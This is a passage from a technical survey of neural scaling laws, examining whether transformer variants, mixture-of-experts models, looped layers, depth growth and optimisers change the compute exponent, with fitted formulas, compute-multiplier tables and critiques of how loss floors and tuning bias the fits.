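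Such a gap can look like a difference in exponent when it is really a difference in floor. Suppose a model can use only the last 100 tokens. Its loss can't fall below the entropy of the next token given those 100 tokens, which is higher than the entropy given the whole passage, so its floor is higher than the transformer's. If a researcher fits it with the transformer's floor, its exponent comes out too low, as in the earlier example of a wrong floor. Fitting the early and late tokens separately would help distinguish the two explanations.

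Within the transformer family, Kaplan and colleagues found that shape matters little. A model with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3 percent of one with 48 narrower layers. Even so, with their parameter exponent of 0.076, it takes about 1.5 times as many parameters to make up for a 3 percent higher loss. This difference is in the coefficient rather than the exponent. When they left the embedding table out of the parameter count, models of different depths followed a single trend, apart from those with fewer than two layers or extreme proportions. When they included the table, loss seemed to depend strongly on depth.

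### Ten architectures and one recipe

In the broadest challenge to the common view, *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues at Google trained more than 100 models of ten architectures, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They concluded that architectures scale very differently and that the ordinary transformer scales best, even though other designs beat it at some sizes. Their slopes for loss against compute range from 0.54 for the transformer to 0.08 for ALBERT, which shares one set of weights across its layers. The Performer, which approximates attention with less computation, has a slope of 0.25.

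Tay and colleagues fitted a straight line to the loss itself, not its logarithm, against the logarithm of compute, so these slopes are not power-law exponents. The transformer's slope of 0.54 means that its loss falls by 0.54 nats for each tenfold increase in compute. A power law flattens on such a plot as compute grows, so an architecture gets a lower slope simply because its largest model used more compute. The losses in the paper's main table reproduce the transformer's slope but not several others. For the Performer they give 0.49 rather than the reported 0.25, perhaps because the fit included additional runs.

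Compute multipliers are more informative. All the models were trained for the same number of steps, so training compute is proportional to the compute used in one pass through the model, which the paper lists. Interpolating between the listed losses gives the following multipliers for two of the comparisons. Mixture of Softmaxes is a transformer whose output layer blends several probability distributions instead of using one.

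| Model size | Transformer over Performer | Mixture of Softmaxes over transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Base | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| Large | 13 | 1.3 |

The transformer's advantage over the Performer grows about fivefold while compute grows about ninefold. A difference in exponent would produce this pattern, but so would a higher loss floor for the Performer, whose loss fell by only 3 percent from the base to the large size, against 8 percent for the transformer. Mixture of Softmaxes was slightly better than the transformer at all three sizes, with no clear trend in its advantage. Its published slope is still well below the transformer's (0.43 against 0.54), so a developer going by the slopes alone would have rejected it.

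The training recipe is a further weakness. Tay and colleagues used the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule and number of steps for every model, and took most of these settings from T5, an ordinary transformer. This made the comparison simple but may have favoured ordinary transformers. Every model also saw the same amount of text, so the slopes mostly reflect growth in model size alone, whereas γ describes growth in both model size and data.

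Newer designs such as state-space models and xLSTM, a recent revision of the LSTM, also avoid computing full attention, but they carry information forward differently from the Performer, so its poor result is not evidence about them. They need their own comparison with a transformer, with separate tuning and enough long passages in the test text to show whether their floor differs.

In these experiments, loss was also a poor guide to performance on tasks. As the MLP-Mixer, which has no attention in its encoder, grew from 67 million to 2.9 billion parameters, its loss fell from 2.15 to 1.61 nats. But its score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, also fell, from 65 to 57. Even a reliable difference in exponent would therefore not be enough to show which architecture is more useful.

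### Can an optimiser change the exponent?

Hestness and colleagues found that optimisers, like architectures, moved the curve without changing its slope. Chen and colleagues cite a claim that Muon improves compute efficiency by a constant 40 percent, which fits that pattern. With an exponent γ of 0.15, multiplying compute efficiency by 1.4 lowers reducible loss by about 5 percent at every budget. If Muon also raised the exponent from 0.15 to 0.16, the multiplier would grow from 1.4 to about 2.2 over a thousandfold increase in compute. Experiments over such a range should be able to detect that growth.

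Uneven tuning could also produce such a trend. If a team tunes only the new optimiser at every size, that optimiser's advantage can grow or shrink with scale for the same reason that Kaplan and colleagues' fixed warm-up distorted their results.

### Mixture-of-experts models against dense transformers

MoE models are now a mainstream design for large language models, so their exponent matters in practice. An ordinary, or dense, transformer uses all its parameters for every token. An MoE layer replaces the feed-forward network with a set of experts, and a small router selects which of them process each token. The total number of parameters can therefore grow while the number active per token, which largely determines the compute, stays nearly the same.

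Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, trained over 100 MoE models and a set of dense ones for comparison. They gave each MoE layer 64 times the feed-forward parameters of a dense layer. They also varied the granularity G. At a granularity of 8, for instance, each expert is split into 8 smaller ones, and every token goes to 8 times as many of them, so the active parameters stay the same. The fitted law for the MoE models is

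L = 0.47 + (2.1·G^(−0.58) + 18.1)·N^(−0.115) + 30.8·D^(−0.147)

where N is the total number of parameters outside the embedding table. Finer experts lower the coefficient on N and leave its exponent alone. That is an assumption of the formula, though. Krajewski and colleagues chose a form in which the exponent cannot depend on granularity.

Leaving granularity aside, the usual formula γ = αβ/(α+β) gives the compute exponents.

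| Model | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE | 0.115 | 0.147 | 0.0645 |
| Dense | 0.126 | 0.127 | 0.0632 |

The MoE models have a better data exponent but a worse parameter exponent, and the two differences almost cancel, leaving a gap of 0.0013 in γ. An error of 0.02 in the MoE models' β, the noise that Bansal and colleagues estimated for translation, would change γ by about 0.004, which is more than the gap.

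Krajewski and colleagues nevertheless report that the advantage of MoE widens with scale. They estimate that a dense model needs 20 times the compute to match a compute-optimal MoE model trained with 10^20 FLOP, and more than 40 times at 10^25. The difference in γ accounts for only a small part of this increase, since it would raise the multiplier by about a quarter over that range. Finer experts account for some of the rest, because the best granularity rises from 16 to 64 over roughly the same range. Routing also takes up a smaller share of the compute as models get wider, because routing compute grows with the width and the rest grows with its square. The widening advantage therefore comes mostly from redesigning the MoE model as the compute budget grows. The gain from redesign is limited, because the coefficient on N cannot fall below 18.1 even with infinitely fine experts.

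The projection to 10^25 FLOP also extrapolates five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. The largest MoE model had 3.7 billion parameters, of which about 86 million were active, and the longest training run used 130 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, no run used more than about 7 × 10^19 FLOP.

The floor matters even more here than in the examples with two similar architectures. Krajewski and colleagues fitted a floor of 0.47 nats to the MoE runs and used it for the dense models too. Sharing a floor is sensible, but 0.47 is far below the 1.7 to 1.9 nats that various teams have fitted to the Chinchilla runs. The floors need not agree, because the text and the tokens differ. But if the true floor were 1.7, the same two loss curves would have slopes of about 0.13 for MoE and 0.11 for dense models between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP. Raising the floor steepens the MoE line more because the MoE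 models have much lower loss at equal compute, so they lose a larger share of their loss above the floor. Whether the two exponents are nearly equal therefore depends on the floor, which these experiments determine poorly.

The breakdown into terms is another reason for caution. At 10^20 FLOP, about three quarters of the MoE models' advantage comes from the data term, although both kinds of model learn from the same text. MoE models may learn more from each token. But the floor and the two exponents can offset each other in a fit, so the split between the terms could be wrong even if the predicted losses are right.

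An earlier law predicted the opposite, that dense models would win above about a trillion parameters. As Krajewski and colleagues describe it, Clark and colleagues (2022) trained all their models on 130 billion tokens and let the exponent on the number of experts depend on model size. The benefit of extra experts shrank as models grew. The same formula can be rearranged to make the parameter exponent depend on the number of experts, and so on the architecture. Krajewski and colleagues attribute Clark and colleagues' result to the fixed amount of data, which leaves the largest models badly undertrained, and to the fixed size of the experts. When they chose the best amount of data for each model, the predicted advantage of large dense models disappeared.

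### Total or active parameters

In the law that Krajewski and colleagues fitted, N is the total number of parameters. Their comparison with dense models looks very different if N is the number of active parameters instead. In each transformer block, attention has about 4d² parameters and the feed-forward network 8d², where d is the model's width. Multiplying only the feed-forward part by 64 gives 516d² total parameters, which is 43 times the 12d² that are active.

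A dense model with one billion parameters has a parameter term of 1.20 nats. At a granularity of 16, an MoE model with one billion total parameters has a term of 1.71, which is much worse, while one with one billion active parameters (43 billion in total) has a term of 1.11, which is somewhat better. The ratio of total to active parameters is fixed, so switching from one count to the other multiplies the coefficient by a constant and leaves α at 0.115.

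That is no longer true when the ratio changes with scale, as it does in practice. Qwen3-30B-A3B activates 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters, and the much larger Kimi-K2 activates 32 billion of a trillion. Between them, the total grows roughly as the 1.5th power of the active count. If loss depended only on total parameters, with an exponent of 0.115, its exponent in active parameters would be about 0.17. A team that plotted loss against active parameters would report a much larger exponent for MoE, but only because the larger models were also sparser.

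Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, avoid the choice by including both counts. At Tencent they ran 446 experiments with up to 3.4 billion total parameters and 50 billion tokens, then checked the law on models of up to 9 billion parameters and on runs of up to 100 billion tokens. A Chinchilla-style law in total parameters and data alone had an average validation error of 0.018 nats. Adding active parameters cut this to 0.0125, and further terms for the number of active experts and the share of experts that every token uses brought it down to 0.0059. Leaving out those further terms, the law has the form

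L = E + A·N^(−α) + A′·N_a^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

where N is the total and N_a the active number of parameters. The fitted values are E = 1.82, α = 0.238 and β = 0.469.

Under this form, making models sparser as they grow can raise the local exponent but not the long-run one. The term in N then shrinks faster than the term in N_a, so the curve is steeper for a while. Eventually the term in N_a dominates the shortfall from limited model size, and it still shrinks with an exponent of 0.238. Under a law that counts only total parameters, growing sparsity can raise the long-run exponent too.

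For a model with a trillion total parameters, Zhao and colleagues derive a compute exponent of 0.158. That is more than twice the 0.065 implied by the other MoE law, and within the range of 0.155 to 0.199 from fits to the dense Chinchilla runs. The different floors, 0.47 and 1.82 nats, explain much of the gap between the two MoE values, so the gap does not show that MoE models improved between 2024 and 2025. The Chinchilla runs used other data, and the exponent of 0.158 has no dense baseline from the same experiments, so the similar values do not show that MoE models scale just like dense ones. The configurations that Zhao and colleagues list, from 247 million to 4 billion parameters, also all use the same peak learning rate, so poor tuning at some sizes may have affected the slope.

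NESTOR and a standard MoE model had equal exponents in a direct comparison, but both are sparse designs. Claims of a larger change in exponent mostly concern designs that add layers during training or run the same layers repeatedly.

Theory gives some support to a common exponent for dense and MoE models. In *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026) derives the same exponents for both if an MoE model's size is measured by its active parameters. Routing adds a separate term that can shift where one design overtakes the other. The result is a worst-case upper bound on squared error, not on the loss used for language models, and it applies only to a restricted class of models. Real MoE models could have a better exponent without contradicting the bound, for example if their experts specialise in ways the bound does not account for.

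## What does running the same layers repeatedly do to the scaling law?

Running a block of layers several times lowers a model's loss, but by less than adding the same number of new layers would. At equal training compute on fresh text, looping mostly worsens the coefficient of the scaling law and leaves the exponent γ roughly unchanged. The claims of a better γ concern adding depth partway through training and rescaling the signal between blocks, two features that can accompany loops. Loops look more attractive when memory or data, rather than compute, is scarce.

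### Compute without parameters

A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a token's state, which is the list of numbers that represents the token, computes an adjustment and adds it to the state. An ordinary 20-layer transformer has 20 sets of weights and uses each set once per token. A looped transformer uses some of its sets several times per token.

A common design has three parts. The prelude, a few ordinary layers, runs once and turns the tokens into an internal representation. The core runs r times, each pass starting from the output of the previous one. The coda, also a few ordinary layers, runs once and produces the prediction. Only the core reuses its weights, so the layers at either end can specialise in processing the input and making predictions.

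The core also needs repeated access to the text, so Schwethelm and colleagues mix the prelude's output back into the state before every pass. When they left this step out of a small model with four passes, training failed, and the loss was 7.40 nats, compared with 2.79 with the step included.

Let N_once be the number of parameters in the prelude and coda, and N_rec the number in the core. The model stores N_once + N_rec parameters, but the core runs r times, so training takes about 6·(N_once + r·N_rec) operations per token. Going from one pass to four quadruples the core's compute and leaves the memory needed to store it unchanged. In an ordinary scaling law, N stands for both the model's capacity and its compute per token, but in a looped model these two quantities differ from each other and from the stored parameter count.

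### What one loop is worth

Schwethelm and colleagues measured how much capacity the extra passes add. All their models run each token through 20 layers. Two are in the prelude, two are in the coda, and the other 16 come from a core that repeats in some designs. The core has 16 layers run once, 8 run twice, 4 run four times or 2 run eight times. At a given width, the four designs therefore use nearly the same compute per token, but the looped ones store fewer parameters. Each design had 29 training runs, for a total of 116. The best learning rate was about the same for the ordinary and looped models, which reduces the risk that uneven tuning produced the result.

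They fitted a single law to all the runs:

L = E + A·(N_once + r^φ·N_rec)^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

The expression in brackets is the effective number of parameters, the size of an ordinary model that would reach the same loss on the same number of tokens. If the loop exponent φ were 1, all four designs would perform equally well with the same compute. If φ were 0, the extra passes would use compute without lowering the loss.

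The fit gave φ = 0.46, with a 95 percent interval from 0.41 to 0.53. Four passes make the core equivalent to one with 1.89 times its stored parameters, and eight passes make it equivalent to one with 2.6 times. Smaller and larger compute budgets gave similar values when fitted separately (0.44 and 0.49). A larger set of 240 runs, which included models with 18 and 24 executed layers, gave 0.47.

An ordinary 20-layer model with a billion parameters has 50 million per layer. The looped version with four passes has two prelude layers, four core layers and two coda layers. These eight layers hold 400 million parameters, and the small layer that mixes in the prelude's output brings the total to about 410 million. The prelude and coda contribute 200 million effective parameters, and the core contributes 200 million times 1.89, or about 380 million. So the looped model performs like an ordinary model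 with 580 million parameters, though it stores only about 410 million. But each token still passes through 20 layers, so the looped model takes as much compute to train as the billion-parameter model.

The same arithmetic gives the compute multiplier. Suppose a looped model uses as much compute per token as an ordinary model with P parameters, but has the effective capacity of one with only c·P. Trained on D tokens, it reaches the same loss as an ordinary model of size c·P trained on D tokens. The ordinary model uses 6·(c·P)·D compute, which is c times the looped model's 6·P·D. A looped model trained with compute C therefore reaches the same loss as an ordinary one trained with c·C. With four passes, c is 0.58, so the looped model needs about 1.7 times as much compute (1/0.58).

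| Passes | Layers in the core | Stored parameters | Effective parameters | Compute needed to match an ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 100% | 100% | 1.0× |
| 2 | 8 | 60% | 75% | 1.3× |
| 4 | 4 | 40% | 58% | 1.7× |
| 8 | 2 | 30% | 46% | 2.2× |

The percentages compare models of equal width and leave out the small mixing layer. The multipliers do not depend on the budget, so under this law a fixed number of loops changes the coefficient but not γ. The measured losses at the largest budget imply multipliers of roughly 1.3, 1.7 and 2.5, so the law somewhat overstates how well eight passes perform.

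A law with one shared α and β necessarily gives every design the same γ. Schwethelm and colleagues also fitted each design separately, and those fits imply γ values of 0.129, 0.136, 0.128 and 0.142 for one, two, four and eight passes. These values show no steady trend. The highest comes from the fit with the highest floor (1.69 nats, against 1.56 to 1.60 for the others), which usually indicates a trade-off between the floor and the exponent. The researchers also trained one ordinary and one four-pass model with about 20 times the compute of their largest budget. The looped model was 0.061 nats worse, within the 0.05 to 0.08 range from the smaller runs. A constant multiplier would have predicted a slightly narrower gap, but one pair of runs is too little to infer a difference in exponent.

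A developer could also add loops as the budget grows, and then φ does affect γ. In the extreme case, the whole model loops and all growth in compute per token comes from extra passes. Compute per token then grows in proportion to r, but effective parameters grow only as r^φ, so the parameter exponent falls from α to φα. With the fitted values, the parameter exponent falls from 0.199 to 0.091 and γ falls from 0.129 to 0.073. As long as φ is below 1, scaling up by adding loops gives a worse exponent than adding parameters.

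### Better and worse loops

The value of φ depends on how the model is built and trained. Schwethelm and colleagues tested two changes at their four smaller budgets, where the unmodified design had φ = 0.45.

Truncated backpropagation is a common way to save compute when training looped models. Training normally works backwards through every pass to measure how each one contributed to the error. Truncation limits this to the last half of the passes, which saves roughly 30 percent of the training compute per token and lets the same budget cover more text. The loss at a given budget improved, but φ fell to 0.38. Both results follow from the accounting above. A four-pass model now has 54 percent of an ordinary model's capacity instead of 58 percent, but it also takes about a quarter less compute to train, so it needs about 1.4 times the ordinary model's compute instead of 1.7. The saving applies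 only to training. Answering a question still takes all the passes, and the best model for a given budget is now wider, so it takes more compute to run.

Hyperconnections keep two parallel copies of the state and learn how to mix them between passes. They also lowered the loss, and they raised φ to 0.65. With two passes, the looped model matched or beat the ordinary transformer at some budgets. Ordinary transformers can use hyperconnections too, but only the looped models had them in this comparison. Part of the rise in φ may therefore come from a general benefit that isn't specific to looping. Schwethelm and colleagues expect that part to be modest.

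The paper gives no error bars for the φ values of 0.38 with truncation and 0.65 with hyperconnections. The value of 0.65 is well above the interval of 0.41 to 0.53 for the original design, but 0.38 is only just below it. Both changes go in the same direction on other measures. With the law refitted to the models' loss on answers to factual questions, truncation lowered φ from 0.58 to 0.50 and hyperconnections raised it to 0.80.

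### Do the gains run out?

A power law in r implies that a model can always improve with more loops. Three groups have each used a different formula for the effect of looping, and the formulas' predictions diverge quickly.

Prairie and colleagues (2026) used the most optimistic formula, with φ = 1, for Parcae, a family of looped language models. Their training law counts the core's parameters once per pass, so a model with N stored parameters has N + (r − 1)·N_rec effective parameters. They used the law to divide compute between loops and data for a model of fixed stored size, and did not set out to measure how much a loop contributes.

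At Meta, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, proposed a formula with a ceiling:

effective parameters = N + κ·N_rec·(1 − e^(−(r−1)/τ))

Here κ sets the most that looping can add, as a multiple of the core's parameters, and τ sets how many passes it takes to get close to that limit. The experiments used dense and mixture-of-experts models with 0.3 to 1 billion active parameters, trained on 100 to 500 billion tokens, with up to eight passes through the core. For dense models, the final fit gave κ = 0.37 and τ = 1.4.

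| Passes | Linear | Power law, φ = 0.46 | With a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 7 | 1.60 | 0.37 |
| 16 | 15 | 2.58 | 0.37 |

The table shows how many extra cores' worth of parameters each formula adds. The middle column uses the exponent that Schwethelm and colleagues measured on their own models.

Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi tested the formulas by fitting each one to dense runs with up to eight passes and predicting the loss of runs with 16. The typical error was 0.257 for the linear formula, 0.031 for the power law and 0.009 for the formula with a ceiling. The ceiling formula also best predicted the loss at held-out model sizes and amounts of data, but by smaller margins. However, the test only doubles the maximum number of passes.

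If the gain from looping has a ceiling, adding more loops cannot change γ. For the dense model with a billion parameters, unlimited looping would raise the effective parameter count by about a third, which would lower the parameter term of the loss by about 5 percent.

It is less clear why the gain levels off. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi attribute this to weight sharing, since an extra pass adds no new parameters. But in their experiments each extra pass also makes the network deeper, whereas Schwethelm and colleagues shortened the core to keep the depth at 20 layers. The smallest model Chen and colleagues used has a 16-layer core, so 16 passes would send each token through 260 layers at a width of only 768. An ordinary transformer of that shape might also gain little from its last hundred layers. Testing an equally deep model with separate weights would show whether weight sharing is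 the cause, but their comparison doesn't include one. The different treatment of depth may also partly explain why the two studies disagree even about the second pass, which adds 0.38 of a core in one and 0.19 in the other.

Mixture-of-experts models gain more from looping because the router can send a token to different experts, and so through different parameters, on each pass. In the fitted law, the ceiling rises as the share of active parameters falls. It is roughly two thirds of the core's active parameters, up from 0.37, when the model has eight times as many experts as each token uses. Tokens still revisit the same experts most of the time. Over eight passes, a token reached on average only 1.7 times as many distinct experts as in a single pass.

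The limit is even lower for loops added after training. Prairie and colleagues, as cited by Schwethelm and colleagues, found that the gain from extra passes at answer time levels off near the average number used in training. Chen and colleagues at New York University and Q Labs, who argue that architecture can change exponents, saw the same limit. When they ran looped models trained with four passes through the loop for eight passes, the loss rose by 0.008 to 0.042 nats. Varying the number of passes during training nearly removed this penalty, but extra passes still lowered the loss by less than 0.001. Letting a model write out longer reasoning is a separate way to use compute at answer time, with its own scaling curves.

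### Growing depth and the boundary operator

Chen and colleagues started from the same prelude–core–coda design but asked which of its features improve γ when model size and data are both chosen well for each budget. They compared eight designs at budgets from about 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, which let them separate the effects of three features.

The first is the boundary operator. In a standard transformer, every layer adds to the state, so the state grows and each later layer changes it by a smaller fraction. Deep layers may end up doing almost nothing, a problem known as the curse of depth. Before each pass through the core and before the coda, the boundary operator scales the state back to a standard size and adds a multiple of the prelude's output. This takes almost no compute.

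The model also grows during training, starting with two passes through the core and switching to four partway through. If the passes share weights, the same core just runs more often. If they have separate weights, the trainer copies the trained core and lets the copies diverge, so the model gains parameters as well as depth.

To test the remaining feature, weight sharing itself, Chen and colleagues trained the same network with shared and with separate weights. This let them measure directly how much sharing reduces compute efficiency. The table gives compute multipliers over a standard transformer. Some of the values for shared designs are calculated from the ratios between designs that Chen and colleagues report.

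| Design | At 10^18 FLOP | At 10^20 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper standard transformer | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Boundary operator, one pass | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Operator, two passes, shared weights | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| Operator, two passes, separate weights | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Operator, growth to four passes, shared | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Operator, growth to four passes, separate | 1.30 | 1.55 |

The multiplier rises with compute in every design with the operator, which suggests that these designs have a better exponent. Adding the second shared pass to the operator gives almost no further improvement. Separate weights are better than shared ones by 6 to 8 percent without growth and by 14 to 16 percent with it, and neither gap widens with compute. So weight sharing worsens the coefficient but doesn't change the exponent, much as in the law fitted by Schwethelm and colleagues. Growth also improved the exponent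 in a plain transformer without the operator.

On FineWeb, a collection of web text, γ was 0.1113 for the standard transformer and 0.1168 for the design with growth and separate weights. On FineWeb-Edu, a related collection of educational text, the values were 0.1095 and 0.1146. Chen and colleagues report a standard error below 0.001 for each slope on FineWeb, so the gap of about 0.005 is several times the standard error. However, these errors reflect only the scatter around the fitted lines and don't include uncertainty in the floor.

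This comparison passes several of the checks that earlier claims about architecture failed. All designs share one floor, each was tuned separately, and the gap is about the same on both collections of text. The weak point is the learning rate. Chen and colleagues used models with 8 to 10 layers to work out how to lower it as models grow, then applied that rule to models with up to 20 layers. If the rule is slightly wrong for one design, the error grows with size and looks like a worse exponent. The gap is sensitive to tuning. When they gave the boundary-operator design the standard transformer's settings, its multiplier stopped rising with scale. When they stopped adjusting the learning rate for model size in all designs, the looped and grown models gained even more over the standard transformer, whose performance dropped most.

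Their explanation is that deeper networks waste a larger share of their depth, and that models get deeper as compute budgets grow. The operator keeps late layers useful, while growth saves compute by keeping the network shallow early in training, when it is still learning simple patterns. One experiment supports the explanation for the operator. When they made models wider but kept the depth at 11 executed layers, the operator's advantage stayed constant instead of growing. They also turned the state after each layer into a prediction to find the layer at which the prediction comes close to the final one. At 10^20 FLOP, this happened at layer 20 in the deep standard transformer, layer 24 in a network of equal depth with the operator and layer 36 with growth. They acknowledge that this measure is rough, since it misses idle layers in the middle of the network.

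### The 7.4-billion-parameter run

Chen and colleagues tested their law at eight times the fitted compute by training a model that grows from 5 billion to 7.4 billion parameters. Its loss was 0.03 below the prediction. This is good evidence that growth still works at that size, but eightfold is too short a range to determine the exponent with much precision. With a reducible loss of one nat, a difference of 0.005 in γ would change the loss by only about 0.01 nats, which is less than the prediction error. They also trained no standard transformer at the same budget, so the multiplier of 1.8 there compares the growth design with an extrapolated curve.

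The model scored 0.387 on CORE, a set of 22 language tasks, against an estimated 0.385 for the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which took almost 20 times as much compute to train. The architecture explains little of that difference. According to Chen and colleagues' fitted curves, a standard transformer trained with the same recipe and text would need 2.5 to 3.5 times as much compute as the growth design to reach the scores of the various GPT-3 models. Better data and other advances since 2020 presumably account for most of the rest. Chen and colleagues describe the comparison with GPT-3 as indicative, not controlled.

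### Why the studies seem to disagree

The experiments in these papers hold different things fixed, and most of their results are compatible. Read alone, the papers' summaries could suggest that looping always hurts, that larger budgets call for more loops, or that looping halves the parameters a model needs.

| Study | What it holds fixed | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|
| Schwethelm and colleagues | Executed depth and training compute | One |
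| Prairie and colleagues (Parcae) | Stored parameters | Rises with compute |
| Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi | Training compute and memory for weights | More when memory is tight |
| Chen and colleagues, fresh text | Training compute | One to two |
| Chen and colleagues, repeated text | Number of distinct tokens | Rises from about one to seven |

If the number of stored parameters is fixed, extra compute can go into little besides more loops or more training text. As expected, the best number of loops then rises with the compute budget, which Chen and colleagues also found when they fixed the model's size. But looping increases the compute and memory needed to run the model, even when the number of parameters stays the same. Schwethelm and colleagues calculate that a model with 1.1 billion parameters and eight passes through a full-length core executes 132 layers instead of 20. It needs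 6.4 times the compute per generated token, and an accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory can serve 16 conversations at once instead of 105. Looping saves memory for weights, but the record of earlier tokens still grows with every executed layer.

If compute is fixed and model size is not, adding parameters usually improves performance more than looping does. Meta's scaling law implies the same, even though Meta presents looping as a way to scale. At 5 × 10^21 FLOP and with 3 gigabytes for the weights, the best model under this law has a billion active parameters and makes two passes. With 10 gigabytes, the best model has 1.6 billion active parameters and no looping. The larger model is outside the range of Meta's experiments, so the second result is only a prediction.

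Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi also trained two mixture-of-experts models with equal compute. The looped one had 0.3 billion active parameters and 1.3 billion in total, and the ordinary one had about twice as many of both. With four passes, the looped model scored 31.5 and 41.5 on two reasoning tests, against 29.8 and 42.9 for the ordinary one. Averaged over 14 tests, it scored 46.7 against 50.2. It fell furthest behind on factual recall, scoring 27 against 40 on TriviaQA. It also needed 50% more compute to answer. So "twice the parameter efficiency" fairly describes only the reasoning results.

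Looping can help more when data is the bottleneck. Chen and colleagues trained models on 100 million tokens repeated ten times. Larger models began to memorise the text, and their loss on new text rose. Extra passes through the same layers improved the model without adding parameters that could memorise, and the best number of passes rose from 1.4 at the smallest budget to 6.7 at the largest. Looped models matched the best loss of the larger models with 2.2 times less compute, even when the larger models' weight decay, the usual remedy for memorisation, was retuned. Extra layers with separate weights gave no such benefit at the larger budgets, so weight sharing itself helped. The effect depends on heavy repetition of the data. With 250 million tokens repeated four times, the best number of passes stayed between one and two.

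One disagreement remains. Schwethelm and colleagues found that two passes are worse than one at equal compute, while in the multipliers above a two-pass shared model beats the standard transformer by 26 percent at 10^20 FLOP. But the standard transformer has no boundary operator, and the two-pass model is only about level with the one-pass model that has one. The remaining difference could come from the design of the loop. Chen and colleagues also add the prelude's output back just before the coda. Without this step, the loss of their smallest two-pass model rose from 3.270 to 3.291, which made it worse than a deep standard transformer.

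### Recursive reasoning models

Looping seems to hurt performance less on tasks that require reasoning than on tasks that require stored facts. Chen and colleagues cite Saunshi and colleagues (2025), whose looped models did about as well as ordinary ones of equal depth on reasoning but much worse on memorisation. In the runs of Schwethelm and colleagues, φ was 0.71 for questions about a passage in the prompt and 0.58 for questions answered from memory. Their results on arithmetic and reasoning puzzles were too noisy to estimate φ, so they leave open how φ relates to reasoning.

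Some of the most striking claims for looping come from small networks that solve puzzles rather than model language. The best known is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) of Wang and colleagues (2025), which has 27 million parameters. Two modules, one updating more often than the other, revise a shared solution over many steps, and an outer loop sends the result back for refinement. According to Chen and colleagues, such models matched leading systems of the time on reasoning tasks with far fewer parameters and far less training compute. A later version for language, HRM-Text, has a billion parameters, cost about $1,500 to train, and competes with open models two to seven times its size on reasoning tests. But it was trained on pairs of instructions and responses instead of ordinary text, so it is hard to isolate how much looping contributed.

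In 2025, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, tested which parts of HRM produced its score on them. Replacing HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size made little difference. The outer refinement loop mattered much more, especially during training. Much of the score also depended on training with the worked examples from the evaluation puzzles, which general language models had not done. These results support repeated refinement as a useful technique for small puzzle solvers, but they don't provide estimates of φ or γ, which would require training such models at several sizes and budgets.

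## Does the exponent change as models and data grow?

The measured exponent often changes along a single architecture's curve. Fixed α and β could produce much of this variation, because the loss is a sum of shortfalls that shrink at different rates. There is fairly good evidence that the data exponent β falls as models get larger, and strong evidence that the usual law fails when models are trained on the same text many times. The evidence that the compute-optimal exponent γ drifts is much weaker.

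### Bends that fixed exponents already produce

The local exponent for data is the slope of ln(L − E) against ln D at one point, with the sign reversed. Applied to the Chinchilla formula at a fixed model size, it comes to

local exponent = β × (data term) / (parameter term + data term)

Take a model with one billion parameters and the original Chinchilla constants. Its parameter term is 0.35 nats however long it trains.

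| Training tokens | Data term (nats) | Local exponent, reducible loss | Local exponent, total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.24 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 10 billion | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 100 billion | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 1 trillion | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 10 trillion | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

At a billion tokens, a lack of data is the main limit on the model, and the local exponent is close to β. From about 100 billion tokens, the main limit is a lack of parameters, and the exponent falls towards zero. The last column flattens sooner because it also includes the floor. If the developer instead enlarges the model along with the data in the compute-optimal way, the two terms of the reducible loss keep a fixed ratio, and its local exponent in compute stays at γ.

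The start of a curve needs a different formula. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues describe three stages: performance barely better than guessing, a quick transition, and only then a power law. Their formula covers all three:

(L − E) / (L₀ − L)^s = K·D^(−β)

Here L₀ is the loss of random guessing. With s = 0 this is the ordinary power law with a floor. Otherwise the local exponent is β divided by 1 + s(L − E)/(L₀ − L), which is near zero at the start and rises to β. They checked the formula on a simulated classification task with 20 percent of the labels flipped, so they knew the floor exactly. The plain power law worked only after they discarded the small samples, while the longer formula worked with or without them.

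On real image-classification tasks, their formula gave the best predictions more than 70 percent of the time. On language-model loss, it predicted about as well as the plain power law, presumably because those runs were already past the early stages.

### A quadratic in log compute

The simplest law with a changing exponent adds a squared term. With x = ln C,

ln(L − E) = a − bx + cx²

The local exponent is b − 2cx, which is constant only when c = 0. The law is then the ordinary L = E + e^a·C^(−γ), with γ = b. A positive c makes the exponent shrink as compute grows, and a negative c makes it grow without limit.

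Suppose the local exponent is 0.15 at 10^20 FLOP and 0.13 at 10^23, which requires c = 0.00145. An ordinary power law through the same two endpoints has γ = 0.14. Between the endpoints, the two laws never differ by more than 1.7 percent of the reducible loss, or about 0.01 nats if that loss is 0.6. Scatter between runs could easily hide this difference. At 10^26 FLOP, however, the quadratic predicts a reducible loss 15 percent higher than the power law does, and reaching the power law's predicted loss would take about 3.6 times as much compute.

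For positive c, the quadratic also predicts that loss will rise beyond x = b/2c. In this example that point is about 3 × 10^42 FLOP and hardly matters. But if the exponent had fallen from 0.15 to 0.09 over the same range, the predicted loss would start rising at about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, only four and a half orders of magnitude past the data. The best achievable loss cannot rise with the budget, because a developer can always leave surplus compute unused. The predicted rise is an artifact of the formula, since a quadratic can approximate any smooth curve over a short enough range but becomes inaccurate further out.

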